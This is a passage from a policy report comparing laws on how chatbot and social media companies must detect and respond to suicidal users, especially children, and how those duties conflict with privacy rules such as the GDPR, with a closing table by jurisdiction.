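Adam's Law prohibits companies from selling a child's personal information gathered through a chatbot or using the conversation to target advertising at the child. Companies may still use this data to protect safety. The law also requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe. A company could probably rely on this exception to keep something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

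The federal Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. The Act does not require the provider to contact the police.

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. A label such as "possible suicidal intent" could therefore be health data even if the user never mentioned an illness, and despite Facebook's statement that it does not collect such data.

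Explicit consent is the most obvious exception. Another applies when a person's vital interests, in practice their life, need protecting and they are physically or legally unable to consent. It might cover someone who stopped responding after describing an overdose, but it would be a poor basis for scanning everybody's messages, since almost all of those people could be asked for consent.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a more useful exception, which allows organisations to use health data without consent to protect children and at-risk adults from physical, mental or emotional harm. The use must be necessary and serve a substantial public interest. The organisation must also have a good reason for not getting consent, for example that asking would undermine the protection. This could support an alert about a suicidal teenager, but a company would still have to justify reading everyone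 else's messages to find them.

#### Facebook's exception for Europe

In 2017, Facebook left the EU out of its suicide-detection programme, withholding both the software that searched for worrying posts and the help that could follow. In November 2020, Facebook and Instagram began using software in Europe to find suicide and self-harm content and remove it or make it less visible. Elsewhere, they also sent flagged posts to reviewers who could contact emergency services, but they did not do so in Europe. Instagram attributed this to privacy considerations under the GDPR.

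For European users, the system therefore addressed harm from content but not risk to its author. This reflected the company's cautious reading of the law, not a court ruling. It also meant that the software acted without the human check that privacy law elsewhere encourages.

The restriction on content review appears to have eased. In the EU records that the Molly Rose Foundation analysed, Facebook described most of its self-harm decisions as partly automated, which suggests that people took part in many of them. Those records do not cover calls to emergency services, and Meta does not break down its emergency referrals by country, so it is unclear whether a software flag can now lead to a wellness check in the EU.

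The first four countries to get Meta's alerts to parents about chatbot conversations were all outside the EU. Law may explain that choice, but so may language, since all four have large English-speaking populations. Meta's planned worldwide expansion of the alerts may help to show whether law played a part.

### Where the duties conflict

A company that must detect risk has a reason to read more, but the GDPR's data minimisation rule allows it to use only the personal data it needs. The conflict also exists within the United States. Hanson notes that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of inferred health data, yet both states also require chatbot companies to respond to suicidal users. A company can reduce the conflict by giving reviewers the limited access described earlier and using what they find only for safety.

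Keeping records is harder to reconcile with privacy. After notifying a parent under Adam's Law, a company must preserve any conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, and it cannot delete the child's account during that time. These records could help a family prove what happened, but they could also leak. Even if the alert turned out to be false, a cautious company might keep the conversation, because deleting evidence of a real risk would be the more serious mistake.

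Parents may also learn more than the alert contains, because Adam's Law preserves any right they have under California's privacy law to request their child's personal information. A company could leave the conversation out of its alert, as OpenAI does, and later receive a request for the transcript.

The law recognises that a parent may be dangerous and does not require an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. To apply this exception, a reviewer may have to read what the child has written about home, which means collecting more private information to protect the child's privacy. The later duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm has no such exception. It applies only where notice is "practicable", and a court might have to decide whether that word allows a company not to notify a violent father.

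Checking ages creates another trade-off. Eichen and Leong explain that chatbot apps can usually rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system. For web browser users, proposed state regulations would allow facial analysis or government identification, both of which involve new sensitive data. A company can avoid the check by treating every user as a child, but adults would then face the same limits as children.

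Those limits include a default of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. The text has no explicit exception for a child who reaches the limit during a crisis. A company could end ordinary conversation at the limit but keep the connection to a crisis line open.

### The duties by jurisdiction

The table includes only enacted laws. It omits a New York bill on chatbots and minors that passed the legislature in June 2026 but still needed the governor's approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

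| Law | In force | Detect people at risk | Review by a person | Reasons | Report errors | Limits on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | Yes, in effect | No | No | No, only referrals | No personal data in reports |
| California, Adam's Law | January 2027; crisis duties from July 2027 | Yes, for children | No | Child learns of an alert, not its cause | Audits, but no required error rate | No sale; limited use |
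| New York, AI companions | November 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | None in the duty to detect |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No, only referrals | No personal data in reports |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Yes | No, it is optional | No | No, only referrals | Separate health-privacy law |
| EU, DSA | Fully since February 2024 | No | For complaints about restrictions | Yes, for restrictions | Yes, for moderation software | Mainly the GDPR |
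| EU, GDPR | May 2018 | No | For some significant decisions | For some solely automated decisions | No | Strict limits on health data |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Main safety duties since 2025 | No, it targets harmful content | Not for every flag | No general duty | Accuracy targets recommended, not published | Separate data protection law |
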